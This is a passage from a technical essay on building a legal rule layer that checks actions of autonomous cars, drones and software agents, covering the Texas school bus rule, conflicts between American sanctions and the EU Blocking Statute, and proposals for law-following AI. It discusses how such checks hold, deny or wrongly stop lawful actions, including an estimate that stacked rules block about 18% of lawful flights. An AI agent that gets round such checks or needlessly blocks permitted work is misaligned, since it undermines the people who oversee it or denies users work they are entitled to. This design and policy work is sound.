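The formulas so far describe one moment, but WAIT covers a period. For this, temporal logic adds the operators G, which means "at every moment", and W, which means "unless and until". Let `start` be the moment the duty under STOP begins, and let `halted` mean that the car has come to a halt since then.

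```
release = bus_moves ∨ driver_signals ∨ signal_off

G( start → ( ¬reach_bus W (halted ∨ release) ) )
G( start → ( (halted → ¬move_forward) W release ) )
```

The definition reads: "A release occurs when the bus moves, its driver signals the car to proceed, or the visual signal goes off." The formula with `reach_bus` reads: "Whenever the duty begins, the car does not reach the bus unless and until it has halted or a release has occurred." The formula with `move_forward` reads: "Whenever the duty begins, a car that has halted does not move forward unless and until a release occurs."

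Two details in these formulas are easy to get wrong. The first is the weak "until". The strong version is true only if the awaited event eventually happens, so if the bus broke down with its lights flashing, a car that waited correctly would violate it. The second is `start`. If the formulas used "the duty exists" instead, the car would have to stop again as soon as the bus driver lowered their hand, because the lights would still be flashing.

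Researchers have already written part of the German road rules in temporal logic, as *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* notes.

### Where sensor facts meet legal words

The names in the formulas, such as `signal_on`, stand for legal conditions, but the car has only sensor readings and maps. Someone has to decide which readings and map data satisfy each condition.

| Words in the Code | What the car can detect | Where the two can differ |
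|---|---|---|
| "school bus" | Shape, colour, markings | The definition includes multifunction school activity buses, which may not be painted school-bus yellow |
| "to receive or discharge a student" | A stationary bus, perhaps an open door and people nearby | The purpose of a stop is not visible |
| "visual signal" | Red lights flashing alternately, perhaps a stop arm | Each light is dark for part of the cycle, so a single camera image may show it off |
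| "signaled by the bus driver to proceed" | A gesture behind a windscreen | The driver may be waving to a child |
| "separate roadways" | Map data, barriers, lane markings | A left-turn lane can look like a divider |

Even the word "approaching" can cause errors. If the software infers it from the car's speed towards the bus, the condition becomes false when the car stops, so the duty disappears and the car drives on. It is safer to test whether the car's route leads past the bus.

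A change elsewhere in the Code can affect the rule on stopping for school buses, because that rule depends on why the bus has stopped. Chapter 547 of the *Transportation Code*, which governs the lights, used to let bus drivers operate them only while students were boarding or leaving. Flashing lights were therefore good evidence that a student was getting on or off. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 445* (2021) also allowed the lights while staff hand out food or educational equipment. Read literally, section 545.066 does not require anyone to stop for a bus whose staff are only handing out laptops. The car cannot distinguish the two cases, so the builders can add a presumption that a bus with its signal on has stopped for a student, since an unnecessary wait does little harm. The public guidance is also simpler than the statute. In *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018),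 the Texas Department of Public Safety tells drivers not to pass a stopped school bus that shows flashing red lights or a stop sign.

### Unknown as a third truth value

For other conditions no safe presumption may be available, and the software needs a way to record that it does not know. A common method gives "no" the value 0, "unknown" ½ and "yes" 1, and calculates as follows:

```
A ∧ B  =  min(A, B)
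A ∨ B  =  max(A, B)
¬A     =  1 − A
```

With the values ordered no, unknown, yes, a conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts and a disjunction takes the highest. Negation swaps yes and no but leaves unknown unchanged.

An unknown fact should lead to a hold only if it could change the verdict. Suppose low sun hides the lights of a bus that has stopped ahead on an undivided road. Every condition of the duty has the value 1 except `signal_on`, which is ½. The minimum is ½, so it is unknown whether the duty exists, and the layer should hold. If the same bus stood behind a concrete barrier, "not exempt" would have the value 0, and so would the whole conjunction. The layer could then let the car pass without human authorisation, whether or not the lights were on.

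The rule can now be written as a short program, in which YES, NO and a third value, UNKNOWN, are the possible answers to each test:

```
def duty(bus):
    return AND(route_leads_past(bus),      # 545.066(a)
               stopped_on_highway(bus),    # 545.066(a)
               for_student(bus),           # 545.066(a); presumed if signal is on
               signal_on(bus),             # 545.066(a)(1), 547.701
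               NOT(exempt(bus)))           # 545.066(b), (f)

def check_drive_on(bus):                   # action: drive on past this bus
    if signal_on(bus) == NO or moving(bus) == YES:
        bus.waved_on = False               # a later stop starts a new duty
        return ALLOW                       # 545.066(a)(2)(A), (C)
    if driver_signals(bus) == YES:
        bus.waved_on = True                # 545.066(a)(2)(B)
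    if bus.waved_on or duty(bus) == NO:
        return ALLOW
    if duty(bus) == YES and driver_signals(bus) == NO:
        return HOLD("bus driver")
    return HOLD("remote staff, facts only")
```

Each hold specifies who can end it. If remote staff report that the lights are flashing, that settles the doubt, but the car must then wait until the bus driver lets it proceed, the bus moves or the lights go off. After the car stops, the layer must apply the same check to any forward movement, because WAIT forbids proceeding at all.

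A German project arrived at a similar three-way division, starting from the law. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, worked with a carmaker and a law firm to formalise 111 traffic rules for motorway driving. Because many legal terms are vague, they wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects clear compliance and one that detects clear violation. For example, German drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The compliance version excuses only vehicles in a convoy, while the violation version also excuses anyone driving at 10 metres per second or less, since traffic that is just moving off may lawfully bunch up. If a car outside a convoy follows too closely at 5 metres per second, it is neither clearly compliant nor clearly in breach, so the result is unknown.

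### A proposal to use probabilities

A system could calculate the probability that a legal condition holds, instead of just marking it "unknown". *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for section 38750(b) of the California Vehicle Code. The provision allows manufacturers to test autonomous vehicles on public roads if, among other things, a licensed driver sits ready to take over and the manufacturer has five million dollars of insurance or equivalent cover.

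Under the proposal, a language model drafts a decision path from the statute, and a legal expert would probably have to check it. The path breaks the provision into steps of the form `E → Cr` (if there is evidence E, criterion Cr is met) and `Cr → Cs` (if criterion Cr is met, consequence Cs follows). A Bayesian network then estimates how likely it is that each criterion is met and updates the estimate as evidence comes in.

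The paper works through the criterion "on public roads". The car starts with a probability of 0.3 that the road is public. It then receives map data that has a probability of 0.8 if the road is public and 0.2 if it is not:

```
P(public | map) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6316
```

Given the map data, the probability that the road is public is about 63%. Sensor evidence, with values of 0.55 and 0.45, raises this probability to 67.69%. The system then picks the more probable answer, that the road is public, and treats it as certain in later reasoning.

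The method's advantages are that a reviewer can follow every step and that evidence from several sources adds up. But the numbers are illustrative, and Constant and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle without a test on a vehicle. The calculation behind the sensor values is also fragile. A single reading of a road sign raises the value for a public road from 0.1 to 0.55, because that reading carries as much weight as all earlier evidence together.

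The last step, from "more probable" to "true", is the weakest for a legal rule layer. Constant and colleagues defend it by analogy with civil courts, which decide on the balance of probabilities, though they leave open whether society would accept machines that act on less than certainty. A court has to decide for one side or the other, whereas a car can usually wait. The costs of error are also unequal. If wrongly passing a school bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, and p is the probability that the duty exists, the car should pass only if:

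```
p × 10,000 < (1 − p) × 1,   so   p < 1/10,001
```

The expected harm of passing must be smaller than that of waiting, so the probability that a duty applies must be below about one in ten thousand. Probabilities are therefore useful for deciding whether a sensor reading counts as yes, no or unknown, provided the thresholds reflect the harm at stake.

An encoding has to separate the conditions that make a rule apply from the conditions that satisfy it. Constant and colleagues list "on public roads" among the criteria for operating the car, yet in their closing example the car does not start because it is probably on a public road. Under the statute, being on a public road makes the other requirements apply.

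### Choosing a rule language

Builders rarely need to invent their own notation. Existing notations come from different fields, and each lacks something needed to express the school bus rule.

| Representation | Origin and purpose | What it expresses well | What it lacks for this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catala | Programming language from the French research institute Inria, for statutes such as tax law | A general rule with exceptions, beside the legal text | Operators for duties and for "until" |
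| OpenFisca | Open-source engine for taxes and benefits | Formulas and amounts that change by date | Duties, ranked exceptions, events in sequence |
| LegalRuleML | XML standard from the standards body OASIS, for exchanging legal rules | Duties, permissions, priorities, links to sources, rival interpretations | An engine; other software has to execute it |
| Decision tables | Business software; one row per combination of conditions | Rules that a lawyer can read and a tool can check for gaps and overlaps | Duties and memory of earlier events |
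| XACML | OASIS standard for access control | Permit and deny, ways to combine policies, a separate result for errors and missing data | Legal duties over time |
| Cedar | Access-policy language from Amazon | Short permit and forbid policies that tools can analyse | A third verdict and events in sequence |
| Temporal logic | Verification of hardware and software | "Always", "until" and, in some versions, time limits | Ranked exceptions, which the author has to write into each formula |

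OpenFisca, Cedar and XACML handle missing facts differently. In OpenFisca, a missing input takes a default value, such as zero or false. That is convenient for a benefits calculator, but here an unseen signal would count as off. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, for example because it refers to a missing attribute. If it ignored the policy that forbids passing a bus, a general permission to drive could allow it. Cedar's validator can catch many such policies beforehand, but the builders still have to represent "unknown" explicitly. XACML can return "Indeterminate", which the layer can translate into a hold. XACML also uses "obligation" to mean an instruction that the software must carry out along with a verdict, such as writing a log entry, so lawyers and engineers may misunderstand each other.

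The school bus rule works best as a combination of defeasible rules that determine whether the duty exists, a temporal condition that tracks when it ends, and a small policy that turns the result into a verdict. LegalRuleML can store the rule and its sources in a form independent of these tools. A tax rule with no waiting period would be simpler to write in Catala, and a fixed list of permits fits well in a decision table.

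### Linking each line to its source

The comments in the program above link each condition to a subsection. These links let a lawyer who cannot read the whole program check it piece by piece. They also make it easy to spot mistakes that are hard to see in the code alone, such as one in the encoding of Queensland's rule 141 that Bhuiyan and colleagues published. An exception in the rule lets a driver overtake a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. The encoding of this exception instead requires that the driver can overtake safely in a marked lane, which is a condition of a different exception.

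Linking each definition to its source and to the components that use it also helps the team find the cause when a vehicle behaves incorrectly. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a car that keeps too little distance from rail vehicles. The lawyers counted trams as vehicles, but the engineers had trained the perception software on vehicles with ordinary wheels. The team can follow the links to find where the two meanings diverged.

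The same links show what to review when the law changes. The presumption about flashing lights depends on section 547.701, so someone should review that line whenever the section is amended. The legislature amended it again with effect from 1 September 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 547.701* (2026). A link therefore needs to include the date of the wording as well as the section number.

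### What to leave uncoded

Some provisions should stay out of the program, such as the penalties in section 545.066, which courts and the company's lawyers need but the car does not. A first offence normally carries a fine of 500 to 1,250 dollars, and a system programmed with these amounts might weigh the fine against a late arrival.

Open-textured terms are harder to encode. The Code lets drivers turn only if they can do so "safely", and at a yield sign it requires a speed that is "reasonable under the existing conditions". A programmer can create a condition called `can_turn_safely`, but the car still needs a test for when a turn is safe. Builders can code the cases where a term clearly applies or clearly does not, as Westhofen and colleagues did, and leave the cases in between unknown. Only 62% of their formalised rules were complete, and the rest depended on terms that they could define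 only partly or not at all.

Whether a manoeuvre was done "safely" may have no single right answer in borderline cases. In the Queensland study, drivers and experts judged 40 manoeuvres, and their agreement with the encoded rules on legality averaged 84% in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones. A precise threshold would give the code an answer in borderline cases, but the legal question would remain open. A car also cannot ask a person about every turn, so the driving software has to handle "safely" through its own safety margins, which engineers can test separately.

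General exceptions are even harder to encode. Prakken cites the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute entitled him to it, but the court refused because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Adding "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing" to the code would not help, because the program would still have to identify this inheritance as such a profit, so a person should decide whether this type of exception applies.

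By contrast, the Code's rule for passing a stationary emergency vehicle is easy to encode. On a road with two or more lanes in the same direction, the driver must leave the nearest lane or slow to 20 miles per hour below the posted limit, if that limit is at least 25.

A legal provision is still binding if it has not been encoded. The builders should keep a list of the provisions they left out, with the reason for each omission and the person or component responsible for each provision, because the verdict "allow" means only that no encoded rule blocks the action.

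## Finding which jurisdictions' law applies and reaching one verdict

The Texas rule on school buses applies to a robotaxi because the car is on a Texas road. Many actions fall under several bodies of law, but the legal rule layer has to return a single verdict. It collects the connecting factors of the proposed action, selects every body of law that those factors make applicable, evaluates the action under each, and combines the results.

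### Connecting factors

Location is the most familiar connecting factor. A country's law can also apply because the machine is registered there, its operator is incorporated there, the people involved are nationals or residents, or the action takes effect there. If a trading algorithm on a server in London buys shares on an exchange in Frankfurt, British, German and EU rules may all apply to the order.

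Some laws list their own connecting factors. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), usually called the Blocking Statute, forbids European businesses to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Its Article 11 covers:

- companies incorporated in the EU
- nationals of a member state who live in the EU
- other residents of the EU, unless they are in the country of their own nationality
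- anyone else in the EU who is acting in a professional capacity, including in its airspace and on ships and aircraft under a member state's control
- certain shipping operators.

The statute covers a German company's actions through a purchasing agent on a server in Virginia, because incorporation in the EU is enough. A connecting factor can also change while the action stays the same. For example, a Canadian who lives in Madrid is no longer in the residents' category during a visit to Toronto. Builders can write such a list as a rule with conditions and exceptions, as they would a prohibition. They can store the company's place of incorporation once, but the layer has to check where a customer is for each transaction.

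A layer that contained only the law of the places where a company operates would miss other countries' laws that apply beyond their borders. *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, a scholarly note on the leading case about the statute, explains that American measures against Cuba, Iran and Libya restricted trade with those countries by non-American businesses as well as by Americans. Lawyers call sanctions on dealings between foreigners "secondary sanctions".

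The layer should look for every prohibition that applies and not stop at the first match. Lawyers usually look for a single law to govern a contract, and the parties can often choose it, but nobody can opt out of aviation rules or sanctions by contract.

### Borders and uncertain facts

Suppose a drone follows a river that forms a border. Flights are free on its own side and prohibited on the other. Its position reading may be wrong by 10 metres. It flies at 15 metres per second, the layer checks its position every half second, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

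```
margin = 10 + (15 × 0.5) + 15² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres
```

The margin is the position error plus the distance the drone covers between two checks plus its braking distance. Within 40 metres of the border, the drone could cross before it stopped, so the layer has to check the law on both sides. The planner should normally choose a route farther away, since holding in the air uses up the battery. Height needs a margin too, because many zones have a floor or a ceiling and satellite readings are usually less accurate vertically than horizontally.

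The same difficulty arises with facts other than position. A software agent may not know which country a customer is in, or whether a buyer is acting for someone else. As with the bus whose lights the car cannot see, the doubt matters only if it could change the verdict. The layer can therefore work out a verdict for every situation that fits the evidence:

```
V(a) = v       if V_w(a) = v for every situation w in W
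V(a) = hold    otherwise
```

Here W is the set of these situations. The layer returns the verdict they all share, or a hold if their verdicts differ. For example, an online pharmacy's agent may be unable to tell whether a customer is in France or Belgium. If both countries forbid the sale, the verdict is deny. A cruder layer that checked only whether French or Belgian law might apply would return a hold, and an employee would have to find out where the customer is, even though the answer wouldn't change the verdict.

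### Federal and local law

Within one country, national, regional and local rules often apply together, and a national permit does not normally remove a local restriction. But a higher law can displace a lower one. In 2017, a US federal court struck down parts of a drone ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, including a ban on low flights over private land without the owner's permission, because they conflicted with federal aviation rules.

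A layer that still contained that ban would refuse lawful flights. The encoding therefore has to rank the rules within each legal system, using the same priority sign that places an exception above a general rule, before it combines the results. The layer should treat a local rule as binding until a court or the company's lawyer, not a programmer, has concluded that a higher law displaces it.

### Taking the strictest verdict

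Once the layer has a verdict from each applicable body of law, it takes the strictest:

```
allow < hold < deny
V(a) = max { v_j(a) : j ∈ J(a) }
```

Here J(a) is the set of bodies of law that apply to action a, and v_j(a) is the verdict under body of law j. The combined verdict is deny if any of these verdicts is deny, and hold if none is deny but at least one is hold. The action may proceed only if every applicable law allows it. The order of evaluation does not affect the result, and adding another law can never make it less strict.

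If the set is empty, many programs would return "allow", the lowest value. The verdict should instead be "hold", as with missing zone data, because an aircraft is nearly always under some jurisdiction's law, and an empty set probably means the builders never encoded that law.

When an authoriser releases a hold, the layer should change only that verdict to allow and take the maximum again, rather than apply the approval to the combined verdict. The owner of a chemical works can consent to a flight over the works, but that consent does not cover a prohibited zone farther along the route. If an approval could turn a deny into an allow, anyone entitled to release a hold could also lift every veto.

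Some denials will be wrong because the map data is out of date or someone encoded the rule badly. The company then has to correct the data or the rule, with the same review as for any other change, and the layer evaluates the action again. This is slower than clicking "approve", but it corrects the verdict for the next flight too.

### AgentBound and Springdrift

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework for checking what software agents do. AgentBound consults three authorities about each action: the access rights the owner has delegated to the agent, a set of behavioural rules the owner has signed, and a description of the action's effects from the website or service where it would take place. Each returns permit, review or deny, and AgentBound uses the strictest verdict. All the limits they set apply, as do all the steps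 they require.

In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its access rights permit the launch but the owner's rules require a review, so the combined verdict is review and a person has to approve. The approval satisfies the owner's rules but does not extend the access rights. If the access rights had denied the launch, approval could not have overridden the denial. AgentBound lets an action run only if the combined verdict is permit and every required step is complete, which implies that it has to combine the verdicts again after an approval. Kaul and colleagues have published the design without test results, and they leave adding regulators to future work.

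Blycha and colleagues apply a similar restriction to software that learns from past human decisions. The software may deny an action or demand further approval, but it can never turn a deny into an allow. They also describe joint actions in which each party runs its own check and contributes part of a credential only if its verdict is allow. The action goes ahead once an agreed number of parts has come in. Companies in different countries could check a shared transaction this way, but they would have to require every part, or the action could proceed despite a denial.

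Springdrift (Brady, 2026), a system for running software agents over long periods, ranks norms instead. Each norm has one of 14 levels, with ethics at the top and law second, and a strength of required, advisable or indifferent. A higher level beats a lower one, and at the same level the stronger norm wins. Eight further rules, applied in a fixed order, turn the results into a verdict of reject, modify or accept. "Modify" returns the output to the agent for revision and, unlike a hold, does not involve a person.

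Brady ran all 7,056 pairs of possible norms through the procedure. Every pair gave a definite and repeatable result, and strengthening a norm never weakened its standing. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but not that its verdicts are right. Brady's two worked examples are hard to reconcile, because a legal norm outranks the norm behind the request in both, yet the procedure rejects one request and accepts the other.

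Springdrift's ranking would not help when two legal systems contradict each other. It compares the norms behind a request with the agent's own norms, but doesn't compare the agent's own norms with each other. When it compares two required norms of the same level, as it does for one pair in Brady's example, it returns "NoConflict". American and European law would both be at the legal level, so Springdrift would not detect a contradiction between them. Springdrift also scores each output first and accepts it without consulting any norms if the score is low enough. A legal rule layer can't skip its rules this way, because an action that looks harmless may still be illegal.

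### A drone flight into a second state

We can now apply the rule to the earlier case of a parcel flown across a border. The company is registered in State A, and the customer and the chemical works are in State B, so the flight needs State B's confirmation and the site owner's consent. The planner has chosen to land in a municipal park, but the town forbids drone landings in its parks.

| Check | Connecting factor | First plan | New landing point | Confirmation and consent on record |
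|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: permit for this type of operation | Operator registered in A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| State A: restricted zones | Flight starts in A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| State B: confirmation of the cross-border operation | Flight enters B | Hold | Hold | Allow |
| State B: zone over the chemical works | Route crosses the zone | Hold | Hold | Allow |
| Town in State B: no landings in parks | Landing point in a park | Deny | Does not apply | Does not apply |
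| **Combined verdict** | | **Deny** | **Hold** | **Allow** |

The verdict on the first plan is deny because of the town's rule, even though State A's law does not block it and two other checks are only on hold. The layer should not ask the site owner for consent yet, since the owner would be approving a flight that cannot take place. The planner first moves the landing point to the customer's garden, which removes the denial. The layer then requests confirmation from State B's aviation authority and consent from the site owner. Neither can give the other's permission, so both have to reply before take-off.

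This result depends on selecting the right laws. If the planner had sent the layer the route without the landing point, the layer would not have applied the town's rule, and its verdict on the first plan would have been hold. Once both replies were on record, the drone would have taken off for a park where it is not allowed to land.

### How errors add up

Each rule will sometimes stop a lawful action by mistake, perhaps because of a faulty sensor reading. If 200 independent rules each do this to 0.1% of lawful actions, the share that at least one rule stops is:

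```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 0.181
```

Each rule wrongly stops only 0.1% of lawful actions, but together the rules stop about 18%. A company with 500 lawful flights a day would lose or delay about 90 of them. Bringing the total down to 1% would require each rule to wrongly stop no more than about one lawful action in 20,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. If all 200 rules failed on exactly the same flights, for example because they shared a position sensor, the total would stay at 0.1%. If no two rules failed on the same flight, it would be 20%. Builders therefore need to measure the false stops of the whole layer as well as those of each rule.

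Selecting the applicable laws first reduces the share of false stops, to about 2% if only 20 of the 200 rules apply to a given flight. Too narrow a selection could leave out a law that applies, but a flight in Spain doesn't need to be tested against the by-laws of a Polish town.

More checks can also catch more breaches. Blycha and colleagues point out that if safeguards fail independently, the probability that an unlawful act gets past all of them is the product of their failure rates. Two such checks that each miss 5% of breaches would together miss 0.25%. This benefit requires several checks on the same prohibition, so adding another country's law creates new false stops without catching more breaches of the first country's law.

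A test that counts only breaches would miss lawful actions that the system stopped. The benchmark that Kaul and colleagues propose measures the share of correct decisions, the share of violations that get through, delays and the validity of records, but it does not measure these wrongful stops separately. According to Springdrift's log, its checks rejected 1,208 of 4,835 items over 19 operating days and required changes to 594 more, 37% in all. Brady attributes the high rate to active development. The figure includes justified interventions, so it is not an error rate.

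### When refusing breaks the law

Taking the strictest verdict is sometimes unsafe, because refusing can itself be unlawful. The United States keeps a list of sanctioned people and organisations, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. A screening program that finds a customer on the list will normally deny the transaction. But Article 5 of the EU Blocking Statute forbids anyone the statute covers to comply with the American laws in its annex, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". Only the European Commission can authorise an exception.

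The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. It needed these services to do business in Germany and always paid for them on time. Telekom's parent group made about half of its turnover in the United States. On 5 November 2018, American secondary sanctions on Iran took effect again, and Bank Melli was on the sanctions list. Eleven days later, Telekom terminated all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran.

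A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing the service until the ordinary notice periods ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, and the bank sued to keep its lines. The higher regional court in Cologne had held that the statute's ban on complying applied only if an American authority had issued an order, but the Hamburg court of appeal thought the sanctions alone were enough and asked the Court of Justice to decide.

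The Court of Justice held that the ban applies even without an order, because the American laws can take effect through the mere threat of consequences, which a ban that depended on an order could not counteract. The Court also held that a company may terminate a contract with a listed customer without giving reasons. But if all the evidence before a court suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the American sanctions, the company must prove that it was not. The Court reasoned that the customer normally has no access to evidence of the company's motives, which may be a business secret.

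Finally, a national court may annul a termination that breaches the statute, unless annulment would affect the company disproportionately. The court must weigh the aims of the statute against the probability and size of the company's losses if it has to keep the customer, according to the test reproduced in *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). A breach may also be an administrative offence, with a fine of up to €500,000 in Germany.

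This is difficult for a rule layer because whether the termination is lawful depends on the company's motive. If Telekom had dropped the bank because the contracts lost money, the termination would have been lawful. A program that automatically ends a contract after a match with the American list ends it for the reason the statute forbids, and its log will be evidence of that. Recording a vaguer reason would conceal the breach. The layer should instead hold the termination until lawyers have reviewed it.

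### What the Blocking Statute covers now

The statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the annex currently contains American measures concerning Cuba and Iran. Businesses must also inform the Commission within 30 days if these measures affect their interests. The statute protects only lawful trade, and in September 2025 the EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran, including asset freezes on major Iranian banks. Where EU law also forbids a deal, the two do not conflict and the layer can return deny.

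A new conflict of laws may be close. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court in The Hague on its sanctions list. Americans now need a licence to deal with the court, and others who support it risk enforcement action or being listed themselves, according to The Legal 500's *U.S. Sanctions The International Criminal Court Itself* (2026). Four general licences still permit some dealings, such as certain cloud services and pension payments. The broadest expires on 7 April 2027.

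These sanctions are not in the annex, so the statute does not yet forbid European companies to comply with them. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to apply the statute before the licence expires. The Commission could act quickly because it can extend the annex without a positive vote of the member states or Parliament (Social Europe, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*). In early December 2026, Commissioner Michael McGrath would not say whether it will, according to News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). He mentioned a recent notice reassuring European companies that they should keep serving the court.

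A European cloud provider's billing agent could therefore face three legal positions within months. For now, the licences may allow the service under American law. After they expire, American law may prohibit it while the statute still doesn't address it. If the Commission extends the annex, the provider would need the Commission's permission to stop the service because of the sanctions. Builders should store the annex and the licences as dated data, so that they don't have to rewrite the program when either changes.

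### Checking every option, including refusal

The statute is one example of a wider problem with duties to act. When the law requires an action, refusing to take it is a breach, and a layer that checks only proposed actions will miss that breach. EU payments law, for example, forbids a bank to refuse an authorised payment order that meets the conditions of the customer's contract, unless EU or national law prohibits the payment. An American prohibition alone does not meet this exception, so a payment agent that refuses the transfer on that ground may be breaking the law.

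Private contracts also create duties. Blycha and colleagues warn that if a learned component wrongly narrows what an agent may do, the agent's owner may be in breach of contract. They therefore want the contracting parties to limit how much the component can restrict the agent.

To deal with duties, the layer has to evaluate every available option, including refusing and waiting:

```
X = { proposed action, alternatives, refuse, wait }
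V(x) = max { v_j(x) : j ∈ J(x) }   for each x in X
```

The layer still takes the strictest verdict on each option, then looks for an option with the verdict "allow". If the proposed payment is denied but refusing it is allowed, the layer can safely refuse. If refusing is also denied, the laws conflict.

The table applies this to a European company whose customer is covered by American secondary sanctions but not by EU sanctions, assuming that the Blocking Statute lists those American sanctions.

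| Option | American law | EU law | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep supplying the customer | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Stop because of the American sanctions | Allow | Hold for the Commission | Hold |
| Stop for an unrelated commercial reason | Allow | Allow | Allow, if the reason is true and the company can prove it |

The software cannot choose the last option by itself, because that option depends on the company's actual reason for stopping. Without a reason that qualifies, only the Commission can make stopping lawful. Until it replies, the company has no lawful option, because American law forbids it to go on supplying and the statute forbids it to stop.

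### Ways to resolve a conflict

Avoiding a conflict between laws is easier than resolving one. A planner can keep a drone out of an area where two states give incompatible instructions, and a company can decide which markets to enter before its agents sign any contracts. But a European company that programs its sales agent to ignore every customer on an American sanctions list may be making the kind of deliberate omission that the Blocking Statute forbids.

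Ranking the laws works within one legal system, which normally has its own rules of priority, but nobody has the authority to rank the laws of two unrelated systems. A company that places American law above EU law has decided which one to break, and a European court will still apply EU law. The company might make that choice by comparing a fine of €500,000 with the loss of half its turnover. Its directors and lawyers would have to take responsibility for that decision, and the layer should not record the result as "allow".

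Permission can remove the conflict. The company can ask the Commission for permission to comply, or ask the American authorities for a licence to keep supplying. The Commission grants its authorisation only if non-compliance would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. An implementing regulation lists the factors it considers, including a pending investigation in the foreign country, subsidiaries there, losses that could threaten the company's survival, and whether the company could reasonably have avoided the damage. The Hamburg court expected the Commission to grant authorisations sparingly and thought that a risk of economic loss would not be enough by itself. An application must identify the exact foreign provisions, the scope of the permission and the expected damage. The layer can collect the first two automatically if each rule links to its source.

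Escalating to counsel is the right response when it is unclear whether the laws really conflict. Counsel may find that the American measure is not in the annex, that a licence covers the service, or that EU sanctions forbid the deal anyway. The layer can then evaluate the options again with the corrected inputs. If the conflict is real, counsel can advise on the risks but cannot make either course lawful.

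An operator would therefore normally try to avoid the conflict first, then apply any ranking that the legal system itself provides, then ask counsel to confirm that a conflict remains, and finally seek permission. The machine still has to do something while the operator works through these steps.

### The fallback state when every option is unlawful

Suppose the parcel drone is over State B when that state's authority closes the surrounding airspace and orders all drones to leave. The only way out crosses a prohibited zone. Hovering would disobey the order and drain the battery, and the only clear place to land is the municipal park. Every option breaks a rule, so the drone cannot respond to a deny in the usual way, by choosing another action.

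The builders have to rank the fallback states in advance with a lawyer. A sensible ranking puts danger to people first, then whether the harm is reversible, then how serious the breach is and how long it lasts. Under this ranking, the drone should land in the park if nobody is underneath, because the landing breaks a local rule for a few minutes, whereas a drone with an empty battery may fall on someone. The ranking applies only when no lawful option remains, and the layer should record the result as a conflict so that nobody later mistakes it for permission to land in parks.

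Software agents seldom face physical danger, so their choice usually depends on which action is easier to reverse. Cutting off a customer's telephone lines could stop its business within hours, and restoring them later would not undo the losses. Until counsel answers, a telecom company's agent should normally keep the existing service running but accept no new orders from that customer. If the American sanctions apply, the company remains exposed to them in the meantime, so the question has to reach counsel within hours.

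The safest fallback for a payment is often to leave the money where it is, because the bank can still send it later but may be unable to recover it from abroad. If the law sets a deadline for executing the order, however, the bank cannot wait indefinitely. The operator should therefore work out how long each fallback state can last and make sure that someone able to decide is on duty before that time runs out.

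## Placing the legal check inside or outside the AI system

In the examples so far, the legal rule layer has been a separate component between the software that plans an action and the machinery that carries it out. Builders can also train or instruct the AI system to refuse illegal actions, or rely on a check by the other party to a transaction. Suppose a purchasing agent is asked to order a restricted chemical, but its company lacks the required permit. An agent trained or instructed to follow the law would not place the order, a separate layer would block the order before it was sent, and a check in the seller's system would reject it.

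### Training a system to obey the law

The best-known proposal for placing the legal check inside the AI system is *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They want AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Under their proposal, the law would require this design in some settings, especially government. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) give the reasons for the idea.

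An agent that reliably does what its owner intends is dangerous if the owner means harm or does not care about other people. One remedy is to give agents moral values that owners cannot override, but then somebody has to choose the values. Law has the advantage that legislatures enact it democratically. It also comes from a small set of recognised sources, it is usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

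The argument for placing the legal check inside the AI system is strongest for agents that work for governments. Immunity rules and pardons often protect officials who break the law, so lawsuits deter them less than they deter companies. A human official may still fear prison or disgrace, or refuse an order out of conscience. An agent built only to carry out its owner's wishes lacks these restraints, so its designers have to build in a refusal to break the law.

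Some participants thought liability would be enough for private companies if courts treated agents much like employees. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that victims could still sue, but that liability will often fall short, for example when an agent commits a crime to fulfil an innocent request and it would be unjust to blame the owner fully. Other participants doubted liability because companies insure themselves against claims. Liability then makes companies more careful only if insurers can price or reduce the risk, and cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security much. According to Lawfare, few participants disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

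The proposal would also place legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds this workable because Spanish law already treats investment funds in a similar way. A fund is not a legal person, yet it has its own tax number and separate assets, and claimants can sue it in its own name. A regulator must approve it before it starts operating. An AI agent could have a comparable status, with a pool of money to pay fines and a new review after any major retraining.

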